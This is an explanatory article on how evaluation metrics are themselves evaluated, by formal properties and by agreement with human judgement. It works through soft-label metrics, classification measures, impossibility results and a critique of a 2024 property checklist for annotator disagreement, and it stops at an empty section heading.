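# How to decide which evaluation metric is better: testing metrics by theory and by data

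## What does it mean to test an evaluation metric?

An evaluation metric is a function that takes the outputs of a machine-learning system and some reference, such as the answers people gave to the same questions, and returns a score. Researchers rely on metrics to compare systems and to decide which version of a model to keep. Most tasks have several metrics, though, and two of them can put different systems first on exactly the same outputs. Meta-evaluation is the evaluation of the metrics themselves. (The word "metric" is loose here. In mathematics a metric is a distance and has to obey fixed rules, while an evaluation metric is under no such obligation.)

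Suppose ten people read a comment from an online forum and say whether they find it offensive. Nine say yes and one says no, so the target is (0.9, 0.1). System A predicts (1, 0), meaning that everybody will say yes, and System B predicts (0.7, 0.3). We can score them with Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute errors, or with cross-entropy, a measure from information theory that is also the usual training objective for classifiers. Lower is better on both. On Manhattan distance, A is better because it is off by 0.1 on each answer and scores 0.2, while B is off by 0.2 on each and scores 0.4. On cross-entropy, B is much better, with 0.44 against A's 2.76. The target and both predictions come from *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2024), which checks four metrics of this kind against a list of formal properties.

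Both calculations are correct. A is numerically closer to the target, but it gave zero probability to an answer that one person in ten gave. For each answer, the cross-entropy penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the system assigned, weighted by the share of people who gave that answer, so it grows without limit as the assigned probability falls towards zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so in practice programmers replace the zero with a tiny number. The 2.76 comes from using 10⁻¹². With 10⁻⁶, A would have scored 1.38, still worse than B. Had A predicted (0.98, 0.02), it would have scored 0.41 and beaten B under both metrics.

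### Hard labels and soft labels

Most datasets keep one answer per item, the majority vote of several annotators. This is called a hard label, and in the example it is "yes". A soft label keeps the share of annotators who chose each answer, here (0.9, 0.1). A soft metric compares a predicted distribution over the answers with a soft label. A and B tie against the hard label with perfect accuracy, because both put most of their probability on "yes".

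Soft labels can cover more than two categories. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared task, a public competition on common datasets, that includes ratings of sarcasm from 1 to 6. In one item, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated the reply 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the soft label gives a probability of 0.5 to rating 1 and 0.25 each to ratings 2 and 3.

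Whether such detail is worth keeping depends on why people disagree. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, coined the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in annotation, which arise because an item is ambiguous, a question is subjective or more than one answer is right. She separates it from error, such as a lapse of attention, and prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. Majority voting makes sense for deciding whether a picture contains a bird, but much less sense for deciding whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no when somebody has asked if everything is OK.

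Annotator disagreement is the broader term, covering legitimate variation and mistakes, and real datasets contain plenty of both. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces disagreement to the data, the task design and the annotators. Vague guidelines, fine-grained rating scales and differences in moral values all increase it. The survey also cites a finding that annotators give inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. A soft label therefore records how annotators voted, but not which votes were carefully considered.

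Even so, scoring systems against the votes can reveal differences that the majority label hides. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies tweets that may contain an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise. Its five annotators disagreed on 37% of the items. Two of its models, one of which learned to predict how the five votes would split, scored 0.675 and 0.671 on macro-F1, a standard hard-label metric that combines precision and recall and averages over the classes. The model that predicted the vote split did better on the soft metrics. Its Manhattan distance was 13% lower, and its calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual vote shares, was 0.017 against 0.114.

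The same paper warns that Manhattan distance can reward a model that knows nothing. The vote shares on contested items are close to a half, so a model that answers 0.5 to everything scores well on them. More broadly, *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that soft metrics test whether a model's distribution matches the human one, not whether its decisions are good. That paper proposes penalizing a model less for errors on items where people were split.

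### The formulas

Below, p is the soft label, q is the prediction, and the sums run over the possible labels k. All logarithms are natural. Lower scores are better for every metric, and the score for a test set is the average over its items.

Manhattan distance rewards a small total error, whichever labels the error falls on:

L₁(p, q) = Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

Euclidean distance squares the errors first, so it rewards a prediction that spreads its error thinly over one that makes a single large miss:

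L₂(p, q) = √( Σ (p(k) − q(k))² )

Wasserstein distance rewards near misses. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) explains it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. For labels on a scale from 1 to K, one step apart, the formula uses running totals, with P(k) and Q(k) standing for the probability of label k or anything below it:

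W(p, q) = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, for k from 1 to K − 1

For the sarcasm item, one prediction wrongly moves the quarter of the distribution at rating 3 to rating 4, and another moves it to rating 6. Manhattan distance is 0.5 for both. Wasserstein distance is 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second because it accounts for how far the quarter moves, which is why Leonardelli and colleagues adopted it for rating scales. With only two labels, Wasserstein distance is half the Manhattan distance and adds no information, so Rizzi and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

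Cross-entropy rewards a system for leaving enough probability on every answer that people actually gave, and it punishes confident misses hard:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(k) log q(k)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence rewards the same thing but starts from zero at a perfect match:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(k) log( p(k) / q(k) )

Cross-entropy exceeds KL divergence by the entropy of the soft label, −Σ p(k) log p(k), which measures how divided the annotators were. For (0.9, 0.1) the entropy is 0.325, so even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.325. The entropy doesn't depend on the system's predictions, so cross-entropy and KL divergence always rank systems the same way on the same items.

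Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two, m = ½(p + q), and rewards overlap between them:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The midpoint is zero only where both distributions are, so the score cannot run off to infinity. It never exceeds log 2, or 1 with logarithms in base 2. In the example B wins narrowly, with 0.032 against 0.036. (Rizzi and colleagues print 0.180 and 0.190, which are the square roots of these values. The order is the same.)

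The Brier score comes from weather forecasting and compares a prediction with one observed answer y. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) describes it as the squared Euclidean distance between the forecast and what happened:

BS(q, y) = (1 − q(y))² + Σ q(k)², summing over the labels other than y

For a soft label, one averages the score over the votes, which gives 0.20 for A and 0.26 for B. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. With two outcomes, many authors use a version half as large, (q − y)², where q is the forecast probability of "yes" and y is 1 or 0; *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) uses this form. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that, in this version, reporting q when the true probability is p worsens the expected score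 by (p − q)², which is 0.01 for A and 0.04 for B.

| Metric | A: (1, 0) | B: (0.7, 0.3) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan distance | 0.20 | 0.40 | A |
| Euclidean distance | 0.14 | 0.28 | A |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.10 | 0.20 | A |
| Brier score, averaged over the votes | 0.20 | 0.26 | A |
| Cross-entropy | 2.76 | 0.44 | B |
| KL divergence | 2.44 | 0.12 | B |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.036 | 0.032 | B |

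The four-to-three split doesn't settle the question, because some of the scores are redundant. With two labels and a fixed target, the first four all rise and fall with the gap between the predicted and actual share of "yes", so they count as one. Cross-entropy and KL divergence also count as one. Propriety doesn't settle the question either, because the logarithmic score, −log q(y), is also strictly proper, and its average over the ten votes is exactly the cross-entropy. Both rules give their best score to the prediction (0.9, 0.1), but they penalize other predictions differently, and neither system predicted (0.9, 0.1).

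### Proof and experiment

There are two main ways to decide which metric is better. In theoretical meta-evaluation, researchers decide which properties a good metric must have, then try to prove that a given metric has them or find a counterexample. In empirical meta-evaluation, they test which metric best predicts something they already trust, most often human judgement. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction for data on which annotators disagree. It classes the checklist by Rizzi and colleagues as theoretical and its own comparison as empirical.

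A theorist might require that a prediction with smaller errors in its probabilities always get the better score. Cross-entropy fails that test, and A and B are the counterexample. But someone who wants warning of rare events could reject the requirement, because they consider it a worse mistake to give zero probability to something that happens one time in ten, even when the errors are smaller. Once a property is chosen, we can prove whether a metric has it, but choosing the property requires a judgement about what the scores are for.

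An experimenter would instead show people the outputs of many systems, collect their judgments and see which metric matches them most closely. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, formalize this for tasks such as machine translation. Each output has a human score and a metric score. A meta-metric, such as a correlation, takes all these pairs and returns one number for how well the metric did. A good metric is worth finding because it can save money. Gao and colleagues treat human evaluation as reliable but expensive, and automatic metrics as cheap but often biased.

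This second route also has weaknesses. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports that most metrics for generated text were first justified by their correlation with human judgement, but their developers used different tasks, different correlation measures and human ratings of uneven quality. A correlation of 0.6 in one paper therefore can't be compared directly with 0.5 in another. Some metrics also describe things that no individual can judge. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) makes this point about scores for how a system treats a whole population of users. A user can say which of two results she prefers, but no one can answer for the population, so validating these scores relies more on theory and on indirect checks, such as whether the score can distinguish between systems.

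### What depends on the choice

The choice of metric matters most visibly on leaderboards, where it can change which model comes first even when the overall order is similar. *RankShift* (2026) ranked models that convert document pages into text under three metrics. On character-level edit distance, dots.ocr came first and Youtu-Parsing fourth, but Youtu-Parsing came first on BLEU and METEOR, which score overlap in wording. The full rankings still agreed fairly well, with Kendall's tau (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) between 0.70 and 0.87, and the metric mattered less than the other two benchmark features the study varied. In *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun similarly caution that, for annotator disagreement, the best model under one evaluation scheme may not be the best under another.

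The choice of metric also determines which model people use. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared nineteen methods that estimate how much a treatment, such as a drug or a marketing email, would change the outcome for a particular person. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment, so academic papers often simulate both outcomes and measure the error in the estimated effect. Companies have only real outcomes, so they tend to check whether a method picks out the right people to treat. The method with the best error score ranked between 10th and 13th on average under three of these targeting metrics, on the same simulated datasets. It did better, at about fifth, on a metric for predicting the observed outcomes.

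A change of metric can also overturn a research conclusion. In *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026), Bisht and Agarwal compared six ways of predicting how an unseen drug will change the activity of a cell's genes. They first scored errors with a stand-in metric that weighted each gene by the inverse of its variance. A simple linear regression won, which fitted a familiar finding in the field that elaborate models fail to beat simple baselines. Then they switched to the official metric of a prediction contest, which gives more weight to the genes that each drug affects. Two deep-learning models took the top places and the regression fell to fifth, reversing the conclusion. Bisht and Agarwal describe the ranking as almost reversed, which is too strong, since only six of the fifteen pairs of models changed order. They favor the official metric because predicting a drug's effect means getting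 right the genes it affects, and a smooth prediction close to the average can score well on the first metric without doing so.

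## How can a metric be judged by its mathematical properties?

Testing metrics by theory takes four steps. Researchers list the properties a metric should have, explain why the task needs each one, and look for proofs or counterexamples to show which metrics have them. They then discard the metrics that lack an essential property, or rank the ones that remain. Sebastiani (2018), in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*, describes the benefit as a shift from arguing about a complex construction to arguing about its building blocks. Once people agree on the properties, the verdict on each metric follows from which of them it has.

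A proof covers every possible output of every possible system, including systems nobody has built yet, and a single counterexample refutes a claim. *Visual-Based Analysis of Classification Measures with Applications to Imbalanced Data* (Brzezinski, Stefanowski and colleagues, 2017) checked 22 hard-label measures against ten properties for datasets with one rare class, years before Rizzi and colleagues drew up their checklist.

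### What to ask of a classification metric

Suppose 50 of 1,000 online comments are offensive, and a detector flags 40 of them along with 95 harmless ones. The confusion matrix for this result is made up of 40 true positives (TP), 10 false negatives (FN), 95 false positives (FP) and 855 true negatives (TN). Recall, the share of offensive comments that the detector flagged, is 0.8. Specificity, the share of harmless comments that it did not flag, is 0.9. Precision, the share of flagged comments that were offensive, is only 0.30.

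Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The detector's accuracy is 0.895, lower than the 0.95 of a useless program that answers "not offensive" every time. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and specificity. The useless program has a recall of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, far below the detector's 0.85.

The table adds two other common metrics. F1 combines precision and recall in the formula 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between predicted and true labels:

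MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √( (TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN) )

| Metric | Detector, 5% offensive | Always "no", 5% offensive | Detector, 50% offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.895 | 0.950 | 0.850 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.850 | 0.500 | 0.850 |
| F1 | 0.432 | 0 | 0.842 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.446 | undefined (0/0) | 0.704 |

*Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) turns intuitions about such cases into definitions. Monotonicity means that correcting one mistake always improves the score. Symmetry means that exchanging the predicted and true labels leaves the score unchanged. Balanced accuracy isn't symmetric. Exchanging the labels turns recall into precision and lowers the detector's score from 0.85 to 0.64.

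A metric has a constant baseline if random guessing gets the same expected score whatever the sizes of the true classes and however often the guesser says yes. Accuracy has no such baseline. On the 1,000 comments, someone who flags 5% at random can expect an accuracy of 0.905, and someone who flags half of them can expect 0.5. Both can expect a balanced accuracy of 0.5, because flagging a share b at random gives a recall of b and a specificity of 1 − b. (The definition leaves out guessers who put everything in one class.)

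A metric meets the distance requirement if subtracting it from its maximum gives something that behaves like a distance. The result must obey the triangle inequality, so that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. Gösgens and colleagues argue that this is useful when the labels in a test set only approximate the truth, because a distance limits how much the score against those labels can differ from the score against the true ones.

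Prevalence invariance, a property from *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024), means that the score stays the same when a class becomes more or less common in the test set, as long as the classifier treats each class as before. In the table, the detector has the same recall and specificity on both test sets, but its F1 nearly doubles when offensive comments become common. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) restates an exact test for this property, that a two-class metric is prevalence-invariant if and only if it depends on recall and specificity alone. This is because invariance allows us to divide the counts for each class by that class's total without changing the score, which leaves only recall, specificity and their complements in the matrix.

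Prati and Johari note that a constant baseline does not imply prevalence invariance, nor the reverse. The Matthews correlation gives random guessers an expected score of zero, but the detector's score rises from 0.446 to 0.704 when only the class balance changes. Recall is prevalence-invariant, but a random guesser can raise it by predicting the positive class more often.

### Three properties that cannot go together

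The table below gives verdicts for two classes. The prevalence column shows the results of the recall-and-specificity test, and the other columns come from Gösgens and colleagues. The Jaccard index is TP / (TP + FP + FN), and Cohen's kappa is accuracy corrected for chance agreement. Gösgens and colleagues introduced the metrics in the last two rows to classification.

| Metric | Monotone | Symmetric | Distance | Constant baseline | Prevalence-invariant |
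|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Balanced accuracy | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| F1 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Jaccard index | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cohen's kappa | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Matthews correlation | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Symmetric Balanced Accuracy | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Correlation Distance | yes | yes | yes | approximately | no |

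No metric in the table is both a distance and exactly constant for random guessers. Gösgens and colleagues prove that no monotone two-class metric can have both properties.

For the proof, suppose that exactly one of n items is truly positive. Let s be the score of a perfect answer, v the score for naming one wrong item, u the score for naming two items of which one is right, and w the score for naming two wrong items. A random guesser who names one item is right one time in n, and a guesser who names two includes the right one two times in n. A constant baseline makes their expected scores equal:

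s + (n − 1)v = 2u + (n − 2)w

The triangle inequality applies to three labelings: the true one, one that names a single wrong item, and one that names both the true item and the wrong one. The direct distance between the two single-item labelings is s − v. The route through the combined labeling has two legs, each of length s − u because a distance is symmetric. So s − v ≤ 2(s − u), or 2u ≤ s + v. Substituting this into the equation gives v ≤ w. This contradicts monotonicity, which requires v > w because naming two wrong items is worse than naming one.

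Accuracy satisfies the triangle inequality, but it scores random guessers differently depending on how many items they label positive. If one of ten items is positive, a random guesser's expected accuracy is 0.82 when it labels one item positive and 0.74 when it labels two. The Matthews correlation gives both guessers an expected score of zero, but its distance, one minus the correlation, violates the triangle inequality. The distance between labeling only item A positive and labeling only item B positive is 1.11, while the distances from each of these to labeling both positive add up to 0.67.

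Since a metric that can reward mistakes is of little use, Gösgens and colleagues keep monotonicity and look at what happens when they drop one of the others. Without the distance requirement, every remaining property on their list can hold at once. They propose a family called Generalized Means. With P and N for the numbers of truly positive and negative items, and P′ and N′ for the numbers predicted, it is

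GMᵣ = (n × TP − P × P′) / [ ½(P × N)ʳ + ½(P′ × N′)ʳ ]^(1/r)

The numerator measures how far the number of true positives exceeds the number expected by chance. The parameter r determines which kind of average the denominator is. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes the Matthews correlation. At r = −1, it is equivalent to Symmetric Balanced Accuracy, which is the mean of balanced accuracy computed in both directions and equals 0.75 for the detector. Under some smoothness conditions, every two-class metric that meets all the requirements except distance must contain this numerator.

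The other option is to use a metric whose baseline is only approximately constant, such as Correlation Distance, arccos(MCC)/π. In the example with ten items, each leg of the detour becomes 0.268 and the direct route 0.535, so the triangle inequality just holds. Gösgens and colleagues recommend this metric when a distance is needed. Otherwise, they suggest the Matthews correlation for two classes and Symmetric Balanced Accuracy for more than two, because the Matthews correlation can lose its monotonicity in that case.

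They also tested how much the choice of metric matters in practice. In a weather service, they compared six cut-off points for predicting rain, over twelve days and twelve forecast horizons. Accuracy and balanced accuracy ranked pairs of cut-offs differently 96.5% of the time. On a sentiment dataset with five classes, the text classifier FastText came fifth of seven on accuracy and second on balanced accuracy.

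Gösgens and colleagues are reassured that metrics with more good properties usually agree with each other. The rain data support this only weakly. The Matthews correlation and Symmetric Balanced Accuracy, which tie on their list of properties for two classes, disagreed in 11.4% of comparisons, while F1, which lacks most of those properties, disagreed with the Generalized Means metric for r = 1 in only 2.2%. Metrics within the Generalized Means family also agree partly because they share a numerator.

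### Different lists, different winners

Opitz checks metrics for any number of classes against five properties: prevalence invariance, monotonicity, sensitivity to which class an error falls in, a score that is an unweighted mean of class scores, and chance correction, which is a known ceiling on what random guessing can score. Macro recall, also called balanced accuracy, has all five. Macro F1 lacks only prevalence invariance. The Matthews correlation and kappa each have two, and accuracy has only monotonicity.

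This nearly reverses the advice of Gösgens and colleagues, although neither side has made a mathematical mistake. One reason is that they use "monotonicity" differently. Gösgens and colleagues apply it to correcting a mistake in a fixed set of items, while Opitz applies it to adding an item and requires that a new mistake never raise the score. Kappa can break Opitz's rule even with two classes. If a classifier gets two items wrong, one of each class, kappa is −1. Adding two more false positives raises kappa to −0.6, even though all four answers are now wrong. With two classes, however, this happens only when a classifier does worse than chance, so it hardly matters for choosing between good systems.

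Opitz wants prevalence invariance and Gösgens and colleagues want symmetry, but it is very hard to have both. If a metric is prevalence-invariant, rescaling the true classes doesn't change its score. If it is also symmetric, rescaling the predicted classes doesn't change it either. When all four counts are above zero, the only quantity that stays the same under both rescalings is the odds ratio, (TP × TN) / (FP × FN). It grows without limit as the number of false negatives approaches zero, however many false positives remain. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to give up one of the two properties.

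Counting how many properties each metric has doesn't help, because it gives every property the same weight and favors whichever metric fits the author's choice of properties. Opitz, who surveyed how shared tasks justify their metrics, declines to name a best metric and writes that "the perfect metric doesn't exist".

### When no metric passes

Sebastiani applies the method to quantification, the task of estimating what share of a collection belongs to each class. A campaign might want to know what fraction of tweets support a candidate without caring about any particular tweet. A quantification metric compares a predicted distribution with the true one, so several formulas are the same as for soft labels. Absolute error as he defines it, for instance, is Manhattan distance divided by the number of classes.

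He considers eight properties and nine measures. All nine measures have four of the properties: the error is never negative, it is zero only for a perfect prediction, it grows when the prediction gets worse, and classes on which two predictions agree don't affect which of them is better. The other four properties separate the measures:

- Fixed maximum: the worst possible error is the same number whatever the true distribution.
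- Impartiality: overestimating a share is as bad as underestimating it by the same amount.
- Relativity: an error of a given size is worse when the class is rarer.
- Absoluteness: an error of a given size counts the same however rare the class is.

| Measure | Fixed maximum | Impartiality | Relativity | Absoluteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, squared error | no | yes | no | yes |
| Relative absolute error | no | yes | yes | no |
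| Normalized versions of absolute and relative absolute error | yes | yes | no | no |
| Discordance ratio | no | no | yes | no |
| KL divergence, Pearson divergence | no | no | no | no |
| Normalized KL divergence | yes | no | no | no |

KL divergence was the official measure of a quantification contest in 2016 and 2017, yet it has none of these four properties. It violates impartiality substantially. If the true share is 10%, predicting 5% gives a KL divergence of 0.021 and predicting 15% gives 0.011, so it penalizes the underestimate almost twice as much.

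Relativity and absoluteness exclude each other, and Sebastiani doesn't ask for both. He argues that the application decides. In epidemiology, estimating that a disease causes 1.01% of deaths when it causes 0.01% could suggest an epidemic, while estimating 11% for a true 10% is a small slip, so relativity makes sense. An airline that overbooks its flights loses the same number of seats whether it predicts 5% no-shows instead of 10% or 15% instead of 20%, so it needs absoluteness. Sebastiani would give up the fixed maximum to keep whichever of the two the task requires. That points to relative absolute error for the epidemiologist and absolute error for the airline. (His closing recommendation swaps the two measures, but his own proofs and table support this version.)

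No measure on Sebastiani's list has either absoluteness or relativity together with all the other properties, and he concludes that researchers should look for one that does. Under his definitions no such measure can exist, which is a second impossibility result. Suppose the worst possible prediction scores 1, the maximum, whatever the true share of a class. If the true share is 40%, the worst prediction is 100%, which is off by 60 points and scores 1. If the true share is 10%, a prediction of 70% is also off by 60 points. Absoluteness requires the same score of 1, and relativity requires a higher one because the class is rarer. Predicting 100% would be even worse than predicting 70%, so under either property its score would have to exceed the maximum.

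### Who decides which properties matter?

The method is weakest at its second step, because no proof can show that a task needs a property. The theorem of Gösgens and colleagues is a problem only for someone who wants all three properties, and a team that trusts its labels may not need the distance property. Symmetry is also open to question, because a prediction and the truth play different roles. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) argues that the problem's requirements determine which metric is suitable.

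One response is to derive the properties from a specific task. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser et al., 2025) does this for "judges", the classifiers that developers use to estimate how often a language model breaks a rule. If the true rate is x, a judge with recall R and false-positive rate F (one minus specificity) gives a rate of Rx + F(1 − x). When two models' true rates differ by Δx, their measured rates therefore differ by (R − F)Δx. The factor R − F is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so a judge with higher balanced accuracy shrinks real differences less. In one of the paper's cases, Judge A has a higher J than Judge B (0.61 versus 0.49), but B scores higher on both accuracy and F1.

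The derivation describes the average difference that a judge reports, but it ignores sampling noise, which false alarms increase. By the usual formula for the sampling error of a proportion, the two judges are almost equally good at telling apart models that break the rule 5% and 10% of the time. For rates of 1% and 2%, Judge B's signal-to-noise ratio is about 5% better, despite its lower J. Collot and colleagues' own simulation of 100,000 scenarios is consistent with this limitation. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the models best in only 75.2% of scenarios, though this was still ahead of macro F1 at 70.7%, accuracy at 67.5% and F1 at 61.7%.

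*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) starts from the harm that wrong decisions cause. Accuracy treats a false positive and a false negative as equally harmful. Few people would weight them equally in prostate cancer screening, where a missed case can kill and a false alarm can lead to harmful treatment. For probability forecasts, the Brier score averages the harm from wrong decisions, giving equal weight to every possible split of harm between the two errors. Cross-entropy gives much more weight to extreme splits, where one error is far more harmful than the other.

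This explains why the Brier score and cross-entropy rank the two systems differently on the example where nine of ten annotators said yes. System A's forecast of 100% leads to a wrong decision only if a false "yes" is more than nine times as harmful as a false "no". System B's forecast of 70% leads to one if a false "yes" is between 2.3 and nine times as harmful. The Brier score penalizes B more because B's errors cover a wider range of ordinary cases. Cross-entropy penalizes A more because it gives extreme cases the most weight. Someone who knows how harmful each kind of error is can settle the disagreement without any list of abstract properties.

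Many researchers don't know the costs, however, and for them an explicit list of properties is still better than habit. People can dispute its assumptions one at a time, which gives them much more to discuss than a mere preference for different metrics. The airline and the epidemiologist can agree on every property but one, and Opitz disagrees with Gösgens and colleagues largely about whether prevalence invariance or symmetry matters more. The list can only show where people's values differ, and someone still has to resolve the disagreement. Some requirements are also hard to define formally. Sebastiani mentions how easily a customer can understand a metric, and how strongly one extreme error should affect the total.

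### What one metric guarantees about another

Metrics can also be compared without a list of good properties, by proving what doing well on one metric implies about another. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, compare metrics by their regret, the amount by which a system falls short of the best achievable score. They prove that a system can have zero regret on accuracy and still rank items badly, because accuracy depends only on which side of a cut-off each item falls. They also prove that a system with an optimal ranking is optimal on accuracy, provided the cut-off is in the right place. For example, dividing every score by ten leaves the ranking perfect but pushes all the scores below a cut-off of 0.5. Prati and Johari likewise note that the order of the scores alone doesn't determine metrics that depend on a cut-off.

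Prati and Johari also extend the test for prevalence invariance to probability forecasts. With two outcomes, the Brier score is the average of the mean squared errors on positive and negative items, weighted by each group's share of the items. A forecaster who gives 0.5 to every positive item and 0.1 to every negative one scores 0.13 when half the items are positive and 0.022 when 5% are. Weighting the two errors equally gives 0.13 in both cases, but the score is then no longer proper. When 5% of items are positive, a forecaster gets the best expected score on an item with a true 5% chance of being positive by reporting 50% instead of 5%.

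Software is starting to include results like these. *aggmetrics* (2026) describes a package that stores the proven properties of 21 measures alongside their formulas. The package warns users about known mistakes, such as reporting more scores than the confusion matrix has independent numbers.

Pu and colleagues find that a ranking's NDCG guarantees more about its AUC than the reverse. AUC is the probability that a random relevant item ranks above a random irrelevant one, while NDCG gives extra credit for getting the top of the list right. If the only relevant item among 1,001 comes second, AUC is 0.999 but NDCG is 0.63. In their worst-case bounds for a balanced list of n items, regret on NDCG can exceed regret on AUC by a factor that grows like n log n. In the other direction, the factor grows only like log n.

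We can't tell from a worst-case bound how often such losses happen. In an experiment on movie ratings, Pu and colleagues compared a model trained on pairs of items with one trained on whole lists. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.9212 and 0.9207, but the model trained on lists had a higher NDCG for the top ten, at 0.2434 compared with 0.2349.

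## What did the property checklist for annotator disagreement find, and does it hold up?

In 2024, Rizzi and colleagues used a list of formal properties to compare metrics that score predictions of how annotators will split. Cross-entropy was probably the most common such metric at the time. For tasks with two labels, they compared it with Manhattan distance, Euclidean distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence, and reported that Manhattan and Euclidean distance satisfied all nine properties while cross-entropy satisfied two. A major competition on annotator disagreement then replaced cross-entropy with Manhattan and Wasserstein distance. However, some of the paper's verdicts are wrong, and no metric can satisfy the whole list. The case for Manhattan distance depends mainly on the property that a smaller error in the predicted probability must always get a better score.

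### The nine properties

The table gives the published verdicts for two labels.

| Property | What it requires | Cross-entropy | Manhattan | Euclidean | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Swapping target and prediction leaves the score unchanged | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Boundedness | The score stays between two fixed limits | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Triangle inequality | A detour through another distribution is never shorter than the direct route | no | yes | yes | yes |
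| Transitivity | If prediction q is closer to the target than prediction r is, then r is closer to q than to the target | no | yes | yes | no |
| Sum invariance | Adding the same amount to the target and predicted probabilities never raises the score | no | yes | yes | no |
| Minimum at a perfect match | A perfect prediction gets the best score available for its target | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fair penalization | A smaller error in the probability of "yes" gets a better score | no | yes | yes | no |
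| Equal perfect scores | All perfect predictions get the same score, whatever the target | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale sensitivity | Multiplying both distributions by c multiplies the score by at most a fixed power of c | no | yes | yes | yes |

Rizzi and colleagues want symmetry so that the score doesn't depend on which distribution is the target, and boundedness so that scores are easier to compare and outliers easier to spot. They want scale sensitivity so that slight changes in a model's performance cause only slight changes in its score.

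The paper gives numerical examples of most of the failures. Cross-entropy is 0.69 when the target is (0.83, 0.17) and the prediction is (0.5, 0.5), but 0.98 when the two are swapped. It therefore penalizes hedging when annotators mostly agree less than it penalizes confidence when they are split. KL divergence does the same, with values of 0.24 and 0.29. Cross-entropy also violates the triangle inequality by a wide margin. It is 8.29 for a target of (0.7, 0.3) and a prediction of (1, 0), but the cross-entropies from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.95, 0.05) and from there to (1, 0) add up to only 2.32. Even the score for a perfect prediction varies with annotator agreement, from 0.69 when annotators split evenly to 0.33 when nine out of ten agree.

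Cross-entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence fail fair penalization on the comment that nine of ten people found offensive, because they score a prediction of 70% as better than one of 100%, even though 100% is closer to the observed 90%.

### More than two labels

Rizzi and colleagues then tested the two distances on tasks with more labels and were less satisfied with both. They wanted a prediction with the right most probable label to beat one with the wrong most probable label. For a target of (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8), Manhattan distance is 0.8 both for (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4), which correctly makes the fourth label most probable, and for (0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4), which makes the third most probable. Euclidean distance correctly favors the first prediction here, but it can also favor the wrong one. For a target of (0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5), it is 0.20 for (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), which has the right most probable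 label, and 0.14 for (0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4), which doesn't.

This requirement is hard to justify for soft labels. If 51% of people choose the first label and 49% the second, a prediction of (0.49, 0.51) is almost perfect. The requirement would rank it below (1, 0), because only (1, 0) has the right majority label. This contradicts fair penalization and makes the ranking depend on the hard label, which soft metrics were designed to replace.

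The other multiclass problem is how to treat an error spread over many labels. Suppose every annotator chooses the sixth of six labels and two systems both give it 0.8. One puts the remaining 0.2 on a single wrong label, and the other spreads it evenly over four. Manhattan distance is 0.4 for both, but Euclidean distance is lower for the second (0.22 versus 0.28), so it ranks that system higher. (The published vectors have missing entries, but the versions used here reproduce the published scores.) Rizzi and colleagues would rather reward the system that got fewer labels wrong. Their formal property instead requires that a metric never contradict the order given by total absolute error, which Manhattan distance satisfies by definition.

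The last example from Rizzi and colleagues is a stronger argument against Euclidean distance. In it, 30% of people choose the fifth label and 70% choose the sixth. One system spreads its prediction evenly over the first four labels, and another puts everything on the fifth. The first system has the lower, and therefore better, Euclidean distance (0.91 versus 0.99), even though its prediction doesn't overlap with the votes. Its Manhattan distance is 2.0, the worst possible score, while the other system's is 1.4. Rizzi and colleagues conclude that neither distance is good enough for tasks with many labels and that a new metric is needed.

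### Re-ranking the 2023 competition

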